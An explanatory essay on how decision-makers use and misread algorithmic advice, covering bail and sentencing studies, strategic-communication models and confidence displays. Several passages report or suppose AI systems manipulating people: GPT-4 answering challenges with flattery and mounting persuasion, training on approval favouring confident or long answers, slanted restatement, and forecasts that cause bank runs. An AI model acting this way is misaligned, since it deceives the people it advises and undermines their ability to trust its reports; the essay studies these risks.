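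The same survey gives less support to the idea that people wanted someone to blame. Participants rated responsibility for their report from 0 (entirely their own) to 100 (entirely the adviser's), and the average answer was 28. They held an AI about as responsible as a human adviser. Once Leib and colleagues allowed for participants' other ratings, those who shifted more responsibility to the adviser did not report noticeably higher rolls, whereas those who found lying more justifiable did. But people have little need for a scapegoat when a lie is worth a pound or two and nobody can detect it. A judge has much more to fear if someone they release commits a violent crime.

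### Recommendations as cover for judges

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined a change in how Kentucky judges received algorithmic advice. After an arrest, a court officer phones a judge, who decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. By spring 2011, officers were using a points checklist to rate each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high, and they could mention the rating to the judge. In June 2011, a law added a recommendation that judges not require money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The scoring stayed the same, and judges could overrule the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

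The recommendation seems to have influenced judges even though they already knew the risk level and it gave them no new information. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a starting level of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing.

Part of that rise could still come from the information in the risk level, because the law also required judges to consider it and some may have ignored it before. Albright estimated how often judges were already using it by comparing defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Before the law, defendants just below the boundary were 7.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. After the law, they were 9.9 points more likely. The ratio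 of these figures suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law.

Albright then examined the boundary between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation stops. After allowing for the judges who were new to the risk levels, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone raised the share of defendants who got lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. That is a 30% to 40% increase, since only 16% of defendants just above the boundary got lenient bail. The 80% estimate is rough because the data from before the law cover less than three months.

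A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only a minor charge and had no risk factors, so judges hardly needed a checklist to see that they were low-risk. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a lenient decision less damaging to the judge if it went wrong. In the model, a judge who requires money bail risks criticism for keeping someone in jail, and a judge who doesn't risks criticism if the defendant offends. Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, with a penalty to the judge of 1, and an offence after lenient bail carries a penalty of 4. The expected penalty for money bail is then 0.5, so the judge will be lenient only if the chance of an offence is below 12.5%. If pointing to a recommendation reduces the penalty for an offence to 2.5, the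 judge will be lenient at any chance below 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance of offending now goes free without paying, although the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

The Kentucky data fit this account, but they include no measure of blame. Albright supports the account with anecdotes, such as judges in New York who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The data would also fit judges who took the recommendation as information about how lenient the legislature wanted them to be, and not about the defendant. Having to give even a short reason for overruling the recommendation may also have discouraged some judges. In an undated abstract for the same paper, Albright concludes more broadly that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which covers all of these possibilities. More lenient bail decisions don't guarantee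 fewer people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates.

### When overruling the algorithm is costly

The same fear can push judges the other way when the algorithm recommends detention. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who faces an extra personal penalty for a mistake made against the algorithm's recommendation. The penalty could be an audit, a public outcry, or psychological, if the decision-maker measures losses against the recommendation.

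Suppose jailing a defendant who would have behaved well does society 1 unit of harm, and releasing one who goes on to offend does 4. A judge who cares only about minimizing this harm will release anyone whose chance of offending is at most 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge would personally suffer another 4 units of harm if a defendant released against that recommendation offended. The judge will then release only those whose chance is at most 1 / (1 + 4 + 4), or 11%. The judge will therefore jail a defendant whose chance they put at 15% after taking the recommendation into account, even though the expected harm to society is 0.85 from jail and 0.60 from release.

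McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the wider damage with a judge and an algorithm that each have half of the relevant evidence. Each gets a separate number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above 0.5. If either kind of mistake counts as a loss of 1, the average loss to society is as follows.

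| How the judge treats the recommendation | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Receives none | 0.250 |
| Uses it only as information | 0.125 |
| Never overrules "jail", uses "release" as information | 0.188 |
| Never overrules either | 0.250 |

A judge who uses the recommendation as information halves the losses from wrong decisions. A judge too frightened to overrule it in either direction gets none of this benefit, because the algorithm's evidence has replaced the judge's own. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings the outcome is even worse than with no recommendation. The danger is greatest when a case is so uncertain that any decision could easily turn out wrong, because agreeing with the algorithm then becomes the judge's main protection.

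### Defensible numbers

People who have to justify a figure to someone else may also rely on an algorithm because it looks objective. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) examines whether managers use the same algorithm differently for these two kinds of decision. Operating decisions are choices about the business, such as whether to sell an asset, while reporting decisions are about what to tell outsiders, such as how much the asset is worth.

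The experiment used 410 online workers in place of managers. Each imagined owning a house and estimated its value, either to decide whether to sell it or to report the value on a loan application. They then saw an estimate from an online valuation algorithm or a human estate agent, always 6% below their own, and could revise their figure. When they knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, people deciding whether to sell moved 53% of the way to its estimate, and people filling in the loan application moved 72%.

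The loan applicants seem to have wanted a number they could defend. Wishful thinking doesn't explain this difference well, because an applicant would normally prefer a higher valuation, yet these applicants moved further towards the lower one. In a follow-up experiment, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate.

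Other participants learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations were within $5,000 of the sale price. This increased reliance on the algorithm from 53% to 65% among people deciding whether to sell, but made no real difference among loan applicants (72% and 70%). It did increase loan applicants' reliance on the human agent, from 58% to 79%. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of valuations outside that range, and forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's.

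The house was imaginary and participants were each paid a flat dollar, so they had nothing real to gain or defend. The loan applicants felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves, at 3.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.4. The researchers also hadn't specifically predicted the gap between 53% and 72%. Still, the result suggests that an algorithm's measured influence in one use may not carry over to another, even when the estimate is identical.

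### How cover differs from information

Advice can change what the reader believes about the case. In Albright's explanation and in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, it also changes what will happen to the reader if she is wrong. Advice used for cover can therefore affect a decision even when it contains nothing new to her, as seems to have happened with Kentucky's most obviously low-risk defendants. If the motive is fear of other people's reactions, the effect should fade when nobody else can see the advice.

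A judge can understand an algorithm's recommendation perfectly and still follow it to avoid blame. A judge who jails a defendant with a 15% risk score for that reason is over-relying on the algorithm, but better training in what its output means would not help.

However, someone who wants protection from blame has a motive to misread a risk score deliberately. The score offers little protection unless other people see it as a recommendation, which is a reason to present it as one. The consultant did this when he wrote that the system had "identified sepsis".

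People can also ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly until they get the answer they want, because its answers can vary. Suppose a chatbot approves 60% of good business plans and 20% of bad ones. A single approval then triples the odds that a plan is good. But if an employee asks up to five times and stops at the first approval, she will get one for 99% of good plans and 67% of bad ones, assuming the answers are independent. Such an approval raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.5. If she shows her manager only the approval, the manager will take it for much stronger evidence than it is.

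An employee who rewords her question to an AI after every refusal but never after an approval is selecting the answer she wants, whatever she believes about her reasons. She may be doing it deliberately, or she may have convinced herself that she finally phrased the question properly. Sometimes she will be right, and a badly worded question does deserve a second try. Someone who quotes the one encouraging sentence from a mostly cautious answer is also selecting the answer.

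### When selective use is expertise

A competent expert should also follow some advice and reject the rest. The judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's example has evidence the algorithm lacks, and decisions get worse when the judge stops using that evidence. *‘Just like I thought’*, a study of police officers, concludes that their discretion could correct a faulty system but also limits how far a fair system could correct their own biases.

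An expert can have good reason to trust an adviser more when it agrees with her. Suppose an officer thinks a new system is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. Her own evidence makes her 90% sure that a suspect is in a certain building. The chance that the system is good rises from 50% to 62% if it agrees with her and falls to 26% if it disagrees, because a good system would rarely contradict something so likely to be true.

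This defence works only if the officer's 90% is justified and the system's reliability is unknown. If her 90% comes from prejudice, she will wrongly rate any system that corrects her as less reliable. Once she has a trustworthy record showing that the system is right nine times in ten on cases like hers, a single disagreement is no longer a good reason to think it useless.

Following advice only when it agrees with one's own view also makes the advice pointless, since it never changes a decision. In the earlier example, where the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, a person who always follows her own judgement will be wrong in 63% of the cases where only one of them is right. She needs to know something about the particular case to justify overruling the AI.

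Expertise should also stay the same when only the expert's personal stake changes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and how often defendants offended or missed court changed little. An election gives judges an obvious reason to fear a release that goes wrong, and they seem unlikely to have learned anything about the defendants in the weeks before the vote that stopped being relevant afterwards. They may, however, have read the recommendations the same way throughout.

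## Advisers that choose their words by how they will be read

Advisers, as well as readers, can distort advice, by choosing words with the reader's likely reaction in mind. The treatment described earlier gains 3 units if it works and loses 7 if it fails, so it is worth giving only if its chance of success is above 70%. If an advisory system writes that the treatment is "likely to work", the average reader in the surveys that Duan and colleagues pooled takes this to mean a 66% chance of success and declines it. She would accept the same treatment if the system called it "unlikely to fail", which she takes to mean an 80% chance of success.

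Both sentences fairly describe a treatment that works two times in three. A clinic that earns money from the treatment would profit from using the second one. Its patients would each lose a third of a unit on average, although nobody had told them anything false. The clinic doesn't need to know why the second sentence persuades patients, only that more of them agree to the treatment after reading it.

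Economists have studied advisers like this since the 1980s. How much influence they have depends heavily on what readers know about the adviser's interests.

### Why differing interests make advice vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the reader but wants a different outcome. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through a version with simple numbers. Suppose an adviser knows what fraction of her savings a client should invest, and every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be right. The client wants to invest exactly that fraction, but the adviser earns commission and wants her to invest 0.1 more. Each loses the square of the difference between the fraction the client invests and the fraction they wanted. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the client can't check it.

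Exact advice can't last between these two. If the client believed every figure, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. Once the client noticed and began subtracting 0.1, the adviser would add 0.2, and so on. A pair of vague messages can last, though. The adviser says "a little" when the right fraction is below 0.3 and "a lot" when it is above. The client knows this and invests the middle of the indicated range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right fraction is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like the client to invest 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses, so she doesn't care which message she sends. Below 0.3 she prefers the client to invest 0.15, and above it 0.65, so she has no reason to lie.

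Both of them pay for the vagueness. The client's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she had no advice and zero if she knew the exact figure. The adviser would lose only 0.010 if she could report exact figures and be believed, but she loses 0.041 because she can't. If she wanted the client to invest 0.25 more than the right fraction, or anything above that, the client could learn nothing from her. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the original paper, repaired errors in its proof and confirmed the theorem.)

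The client knows exactly what "a lot" means, so nobody misreads anything here. If a gullible client believed exact figures, the adviser would mislead her every time, but only by about 0.1. Her average loss would be about 0.009, less than a third of the sophisticated client's. Gullibility becomes less beneficial as the adviser's bias grows, because the gullible client's loss rises with the square of the bias.

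Meanings can also shift when the two sides want the same thing. Blume and Board (2009), in *Language Barriers*, study speakers and listeners who don't know how well the other knows their shared language. A message then reflects the speaker's vocabulary as well as the facts. A hospital system that can print only "high" and "low" will print "low" for some patients a five-label system would call "moderate". A clinician who doesn't know how many labels her system has can't tell how reassuring "low" should be.

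### How an unreliable channel can help

Blume, Board and Kawamura show that a few communication errors can leave both sides better off, even though errors normally lose information. They trace the idea to the economist Roger Myerson, who imagined a messenger pigeon that arrives only half the time.

In an invented example, a fund is equally likely to be sound or shaky, and only the adviser knows which. The client can buy more, hold or sell. If the fund is sound, both want her to buy. If it is shaky, she should sell, but the adviser most wants her to hold and least wants her to sell. If messages are reliable, the adviser can't convince her that a fund is sound. If the adviser reported only the sound funds, she would take silence to mean that a fund was shaky and sell, so the adviser would report the shaky ones as sound too.

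Now the adviser uses the pigeon, and sends it only when the fund is sound. If no pigeon arrives, there is still a one-in-three chance that the fund is sound. If that chance is enough to make the client hold, the adviser can get what she wants by sending nothing, even when the fund is shaky. She no longer has a reason to lie, so if a pigeon arrives, the client can trust that the fund is sound.

Something similar happens in the savings example if one message in 126 turns into a random one on the way. The adviser can now use three categories: below 0.04, from 0.04 to 0.32, and above 0.32. The adviser reserves one phrase for each of the upper two and uses all other phrases for the lowest, so a garbled message almost always looks like the lowest category. The client allows for this by investing 0.10 when she hears a phrase from the lowest category, well above the 0.02 that the category's range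 alone would suggest. Because the adviser wants the client to invest more, this higher investment makes the adviser more willing to admit that the right figure is low.

The client's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Better categories reduce it by 0.0028, but the garbled messages add about 0.0004, and her not knowing which ones are garbled adds another 0.0015. The improvement is tiny, though noise matters more when the adviser's bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, because it then allows some communication where there would otherwise be none.

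Blume and colleagues count misunderstood words as a possible source of noise, but the client in their model knows how often noise corrupts messages and corrects for it. People who take "very likely" to mean 85% regardless of the system's record make a systematic error and don't correct for it. The result from Blume and colleagues is therefore a poor argument for leaving readers confused.

### True results from a slanted test

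Crawford and Sobel's adviser can lie freely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with models in which advisers can withhold information but can't falsify it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the adviser can't withhold anything either. The adviser chooses only what to investigate, but still has a great deal of influence.

In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts when the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report all the results by law.

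With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that settles every case, she convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty and knows why the prosecutor chose this test.

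The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. The prosecutor chose how to spread her beliefs, subject only to Bayes' rule, which requires them to average out to the 30% she started with. In 60% of cases she thinks the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and in the other 40% she puts the chance at zero.

Whoever sets the cut-off for an alert has the same kind of power. On the earlier invented ward, 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Treatment gains four units for a patient with sepsis and loses one for a patient without it, so clinicians treat when the chance of sepsis is at least 20%. A supplier that profits from treatment, and whose software could identify every case, would profit most by flagging those 20 patients along with 80 others. One alert in five would be correct, which is just enough for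 well-informed clinicians to treat all 100. The patients with sepsis would gain 80 units in total, and the other 80 patients treated would lose the same amount. Training clinicians to read the alert would not help, since they already read it correctly.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on the prosecutor committing to a test before seeing the outcome. Software with a fixed cut-off keeps that commitment automatically, which a human prosecutor might struggle to do.

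### Readers who update wrongly

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that whether bad reasoning makes a reader easier to manipulate depends on the mistake. De Clippel and Zhang work out which correct belief produces each of the reader's mistaken ones. The adviser can then plan as if the reader were rational but had a different threshold for acting.

The table applies this to the prosecutor's problem. One judge moves only two-thirds of the way from her initial belief to the correct one. Another neglects the base rate, with an exponent of 0.5 on the initial odds in Grether's rule. In each case the prosecutor knows the judge's habit and chooses the test accordingly.

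| Judge | True chance of guilt at which she convicts | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 50% | 60 | 70 |
| Moves two-thirds of the way | 60% | 50 | 80 |
| Half-neglects the base rate | 40% | 76 | 54 |
| Never changes her mind | none | 0 | 70 |

The judge who under-reacts makes better decisions than the rational one, because the prosecutor has to offer her stronger evidence. De Clippel and Zhang similarly find that a customer with a moderate bias against a firm's product ends up better off than a rational one, because the firm has to limit its recommendations to cases where the product suits her well. If her bias is too strong, no evidence will persuade her to buy, even when she should.

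These benefits arise only when the adviser has its own interest and adjusts to the reader. If the adviser honestly reports everything it knows, under-reacting can only hurt the reader or make no difference.

Another mistake is to treat overlapping pieces of evidence as independent, as the radiologists did when they counted the same X-ray twice. Suppose a result is 1.5 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. It should raise the judge's estimate of guilt from 30% to 39%, which is not enough to convict. If she hears about the same result three times in different forms and takes each one for fresh evidence, her estimate rises to 59%. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that an adviser can get almost anything it wants from a reader who makes this mistake. An AI could exploit it by restating one consideration several ways in a long answer, even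 if every sentence were true.

The order and timing of evidence matter too. According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025), an adviser never gains by releasing information in stages to a reader who follows Bayes' rule, but can gain if the reader updates wrongly. A chatbot can release information in stages over the course of a conversation.

### Overstating confidence for the reader's benefit

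An adviser can use the same methods to help. Suppose a reader moves only halfway from her own estimate to any figure the adviser shows her. Her estimate is 40% and the right answer is 70%. If the adviser shows 70%, she ends up at 55%. It would have to show 100% for her to end up at 70%.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether such exaggeration improves decisions. Participants answered two-option questions, such as which period a painting came from, which US city a photograph showed, whether a comment was sarcastic, or how much someone earned. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. Participants knew it was right about 80% of the time, and its confidence was roughly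 calibrated.

People changed their response about half of the time. The researchers used the responses of 246 participants to build a statistical model of when people move and how far. They then searched for the confidence display that, according to the model, would make people's final answers most accurate. The display could exaggerate the AI's confidence but not switch its answer. The best version overstated confidence substantially, even when the AI was nearly undecided.

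In a new experiment with 50 US participants per task, people who saw the exaggerated figures improved more on nearly every task than people who saw the original ones. In a replication with British participants on the paintings and cities tasks, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points overall (8.5 for the paintings and 1.7 for the cities).

These results don't show that people understood the advice better. The AI was more accurate than the participants on every task (90% to 64% on the paintings), so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. The gains were larger on the two tasks where the AI was most accurate. The same exaggeration would probably do harm if the AI were less accurate than its users. The participants were not experts, and they never found out whether individual answers were right.

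Readers can learn to discount exaggerated confidence. If a system displays 90% for answers that are right 70% of the time, an attentive user will eventually take its 90% to mean 70% and move only halfway to 70%. She is then back at 55%, and the system has to exaggerate more, just as the commission-earning adviser did. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how people adapt.

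### Offsetting another adviser

A second opinion gives an adviser another reason to shift its recommendation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who receives official advice and may also ask her own AI assistant. The official adviser can predict the assistant's answer, because anyone can ask it the same question, but doesn't know whether she will consult it.

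Suppose an official has to forecast how many applications a grant will receive. She guesses 100, the city's forecasting system also estimates 100, and her assistant would say 130 if asked. She averages all the figures she has. If the system reports 100, she will forecast 100 if she doesn't ask the assistant and 110 if she does. If the system could predict that she would ask, it could report 70 to bring her forecast back to 100.

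When there is a 50% chance that she asks the assistant, Liu and Sinchaisri's formula gives a compromise of about 91. She then forecasts 95 if she doesn't ask and 107 if she does. This reduces her average squared error from 50 to 35, but only because people who ask gain more accuracy than the others lose. The others, who rely on the official system alone, would have been exactly right if it had reported what it expected.

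The offset should be largest when people give the assistant moderate weight. If they ignore the assistant, there is nothing to offset, and if they follow it almost completely, the official advice makes little difference.

The researchers also ran a forecasting game with 69 people as part of a university course. When the official advice offset the assistant's error, the average final error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when it did not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an improvement of 15.4 to a worsening of 4.5, so the offset may have had no effect. Errors remained even though the researchers calculated the offset from the correct answer, which a real adviser would not know. The offset also ignored participants' own first guesses, which had received about a third of the weight in earlier rounds that showed both kinds of advice.

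Participants did not know that the advice included an offset. The formula works whether the adviser's target is the truth or something that benefits the adviser, so a person who receives a figure of 91 can't tell which target the adviser had.

### Is this honest?

Literal truth and accurate understanding can come apart in either direction, as the examples so far show.

| Message | Adviser's own estimate | Literally true? | What the intended reader ends up believing |
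|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely to fail" | 67% chance of success | Yes | 80% |
| "Likely to work" | 67% chance of success | Yes | 66% |
| "100%" | 70% | No | 70% |
| "91 applications" | 100 applications | No | 95, or 107 if she asks her assistant |

The clinic that writes "unlikely to fail" because patients will then overestimate the treatment is misleading them, even though the sentence is true. It could have written "likely to work", which is also true and which the average patient would have understood correctly. Choosing "likely to work" because patients will understand it correctly also means choosing words by how people will read them, but that doesn't seem dishonest, and any good teacher does the same.

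The case for exaggerating confidence also rests on how readers interpret a figure. If an adviser knows that a reader who sees "70%" will come away believing 55%, then displaying 70% leaves her with a belief the adviser knows is wrong. On this view, honesty depends on the beliefs an adviser produces, so it can display whichever figure leads the reader to an accurate one. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou compare their method to a nudge that helps people understand what a number means.

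There are good reasons to reject this. Readers can check a percentage against the system's record, and they will find that 100% is false if the answers are right 70% of the time. People also read the display differently, and the exaggeration misleads careful readers who take it at face value. Users who learn to accept inflated figures for their own good also have no protection when a supplier inflates them to sell something. The researchers agree that the AI in their experiments can mislead the user, and they do not recommend the method for practical use.

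One useful test of an adviser's wording is whether it would still work if readers knew why it was chosen. A hospital could announce that its software says "likely to work" because patients understand that phrase best, and patients would still understand it. But if the hospital announced that the software displays 100% when it means 70%, patients would stop taking the number at face value. The software could instead display the true 70% and add that people tend to give its figures too little weight. That might influence readers less than a false figure would, but they could still check the record and decide for themselves.

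### Slanted wording that nobody intended

The exaggeration in Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou's experiment came from an automatic search. The researchers gave a program a model of how people respond and the goal of accurate final answers, and it arrived at overstatement without being told to exaggerate. If the goal had been more purchases, the same search would have found whichever display sold the most.

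Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers, which could have a similar effect. Suppose users approve of 50% of a model's hedged answers and 60% of its confident ones. Training that rewards approval will make confident answers more common, whether or not they are more often right. Readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also placed more confidence in longer explanations that were no more accurate, so training on their approval would probably favour length. This can happen even if the developers don't intend it and the model has no representation of what its readers believe.

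Rewarding a model for users' results instead of their approval would remove some of the problem, because a user who acts on a confident wrong answer will do badly. But this reward still favours whatever wording gets the best response from the average reader. If most users under-react, the model will learn to exaggerate, and users who take it literally will over-react. It also matters whose results are rewarded, because a clinic that earns money from a treatment might count a booking as a good result.

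### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the event it describes. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, give the example of a highly trusted AI that predicts share prices. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves the price in the predicted direction, so either forecast would have been correct.

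Accuracy is a poor guide when a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic, and that they panic whenever a trusted system puts the risk above 20%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be perfectly calibrated. But if training rewards small squared errors, the 99% forecast does better, with an average squared error of 0.010 against 0.048, because a bank run makes the outcome easier to predict. A system trained on its published forecasts could therefore learn to cause runs. Rubi and Johannes worry about this on a larger scale, since a more predictable world may be much worse.

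Historical data contains no cases where the system's own forecasts affected anything, so training on that data alone doesn't determine what the system will do when they can. Rubi and Johannes would like it to be "consequence-blind", meaning it chooses a forecast without taking the forecast's effects into account. One proposal is to hide a small random share of forecasts until after the event and train only on those. In the bank example, depositors would stay calm whenever the forecast was hidden, so the system would learn to forecast 5%.

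The proposal has practical weaknesses. People who want an answer may rephrase the question and ask again, and the second answer will affect the event that the hidden answer was about. Two companies' systems could also each take the other's published forecast into account and settle on the same self-fulfilling prediction. Rubi and Johannes think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and say they don't know how to train for it.

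Checking a system's track record won't reveal this problem, because self-fulfilling forecasts come true. A depositor may see that the system's 99% warnings are nearly always right, but she still misreads a warning if she takes it as evidence that the bank would have failed without it. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a sepsis alert prompts treatment that prevents the illness, the record will show a false alarm.

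### Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

The models above assume that advisers can predict and exploit how people respond. Experiments with chatbots test parts of this assumption, but most study argument in general rather than how advisers exploit a particular misreading.

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when professionals tried to check an AI's advice. They followed 72 Boston Consulting Group staff who used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes their findings from 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model gave more statistics and comparisons to support it. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to try harder, but kept to its conclusion. If they still objected,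 it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its working relationship with them.

The researchers conclude that questioning a model's output can lead to more persuasion, and they advise people to check facts outside the chat, which is sensible whatever the cause. The evidence for a persuasive strategy is weaker, because a model asked to justify an answer will tend to produce justifications even when the answer is right. Counting the tactics in its replies also doesn't show how many consultants changed their minds because of them. Still, a consultant would have been wrong to take a longer, more confident second reply as a sign that the model had checked its work.

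Chatbots can also change people's political views. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

An adviser may not need to give reasons to influence people's choices. In the pension experiment, when the AI gave no explanation, the difference in people's final choices was 32% of the difference between the two recommendations.

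## Trials and records from courts, clinics and a forecasting centre

Participants in most of the experiments described so far risked only a small bonus if they misjudged the advice. Professionals who get advice at work have more at stake, and they also have case files, supervisors and goals of their own. Researchers have studied how outcomes changed when courts, a child protection hotline, clinics and a hurricane centre received advice. Most of these studies recorded what people decided but not what they took the advice to mean, so any role for misreading has to be inferred from the pattern of their decisions.

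### A randomised trial of bail advice

When police arrest someone in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides whether the person can go free by signing a promise to return to court or must first deposit cash. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county tested a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Based mainly on age and criminal history, it gives each person two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of committing a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation to accept a signed promise or require cash.

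In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave the commissioner the printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not influence the case numbers, so the two groups of cases were alike except for the advice.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

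| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner required cash when the tool recommended cash | 43% | 52% |
| Commissioner required cash when the tool recommended a signature | 15% | 11% |
| Commissioner required cash, all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The advice made the commissioner stricter with some people and more lenient with others, and the two effects cancelled out. Adding the sizes of the two effects gives a rough equivalent of pass-through, about 12%, compared with 37% in the pension experiment. The advice may have mattered most in close cases. At one hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence asked for release on a signature. The official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

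It is hard to tell whether these decisions were more accurate, because nobody knows how a person who had to post cash would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve part of this problem by using the random assignment, which should give both groups of cases the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. If the commissioner releases more of those people on a signature in one group, fewer of them must have faced cash bail unnecessarily there.

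In the trial's first published counts, people released on a signature who then committed no new crime made up 52.4% of defendants when the advice was hidden from the commissioner and 53.1% when it was shown. The share released who then committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, these changes are just under two percentage points fewer mistakes, but the margin of error on the raw counts is about plus or minus seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between defendants and also found no significant change. The advice could still have had a moderate benefit or harm.

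*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, reached a similar result. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature release when the commissioner saw the advice, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Yet 28% of all people in the group with advice committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

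Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither involving misreading. The scores barely separated people who later missed court from people who did not. Cash bail also seemed to deter very few people. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to post cash.

That second estimate would be enough to explain the result. The advice moved about three in 100 defendants from release on a signature to cash bail. If one in 20 of them responded to cash bail, the change would prevent one or two crimes per 1,000 defendants, far too few for the trial to detect. The advice also moved about two in 100 from cash bail to release on a signature. Even a perfect understanding of the scores would hardly have helped a commissioner get better results from them.

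The commissioner was also right not to follow the tool more closely. When the two disagreed, the tool usually recommended the harsher option, and following it every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the unaided commissioner with the tool, varying how bad they counted each kind of mistake. The commissioner did better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and the tool did not do better at any ratio they tried. They also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and it too recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioner imposed it.

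The design could hide an effect. The same commissioner saw the scores in half of the cases and might have learned to guess them in the other half, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups.

### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Virginia's lawmakers wanted a risk score to free up prison beds. After they lengthened sentences for violent crime in 1994, they set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The state's sentencing commission built a score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences, and set the cut-off so that about a quarter of them would fall below it. From July 2002, judges across the state received a cover sheet with a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which was ticked for anyone under the cut-off. The score was on a later page, and it ranked defendants without giving their chance of reoffending.

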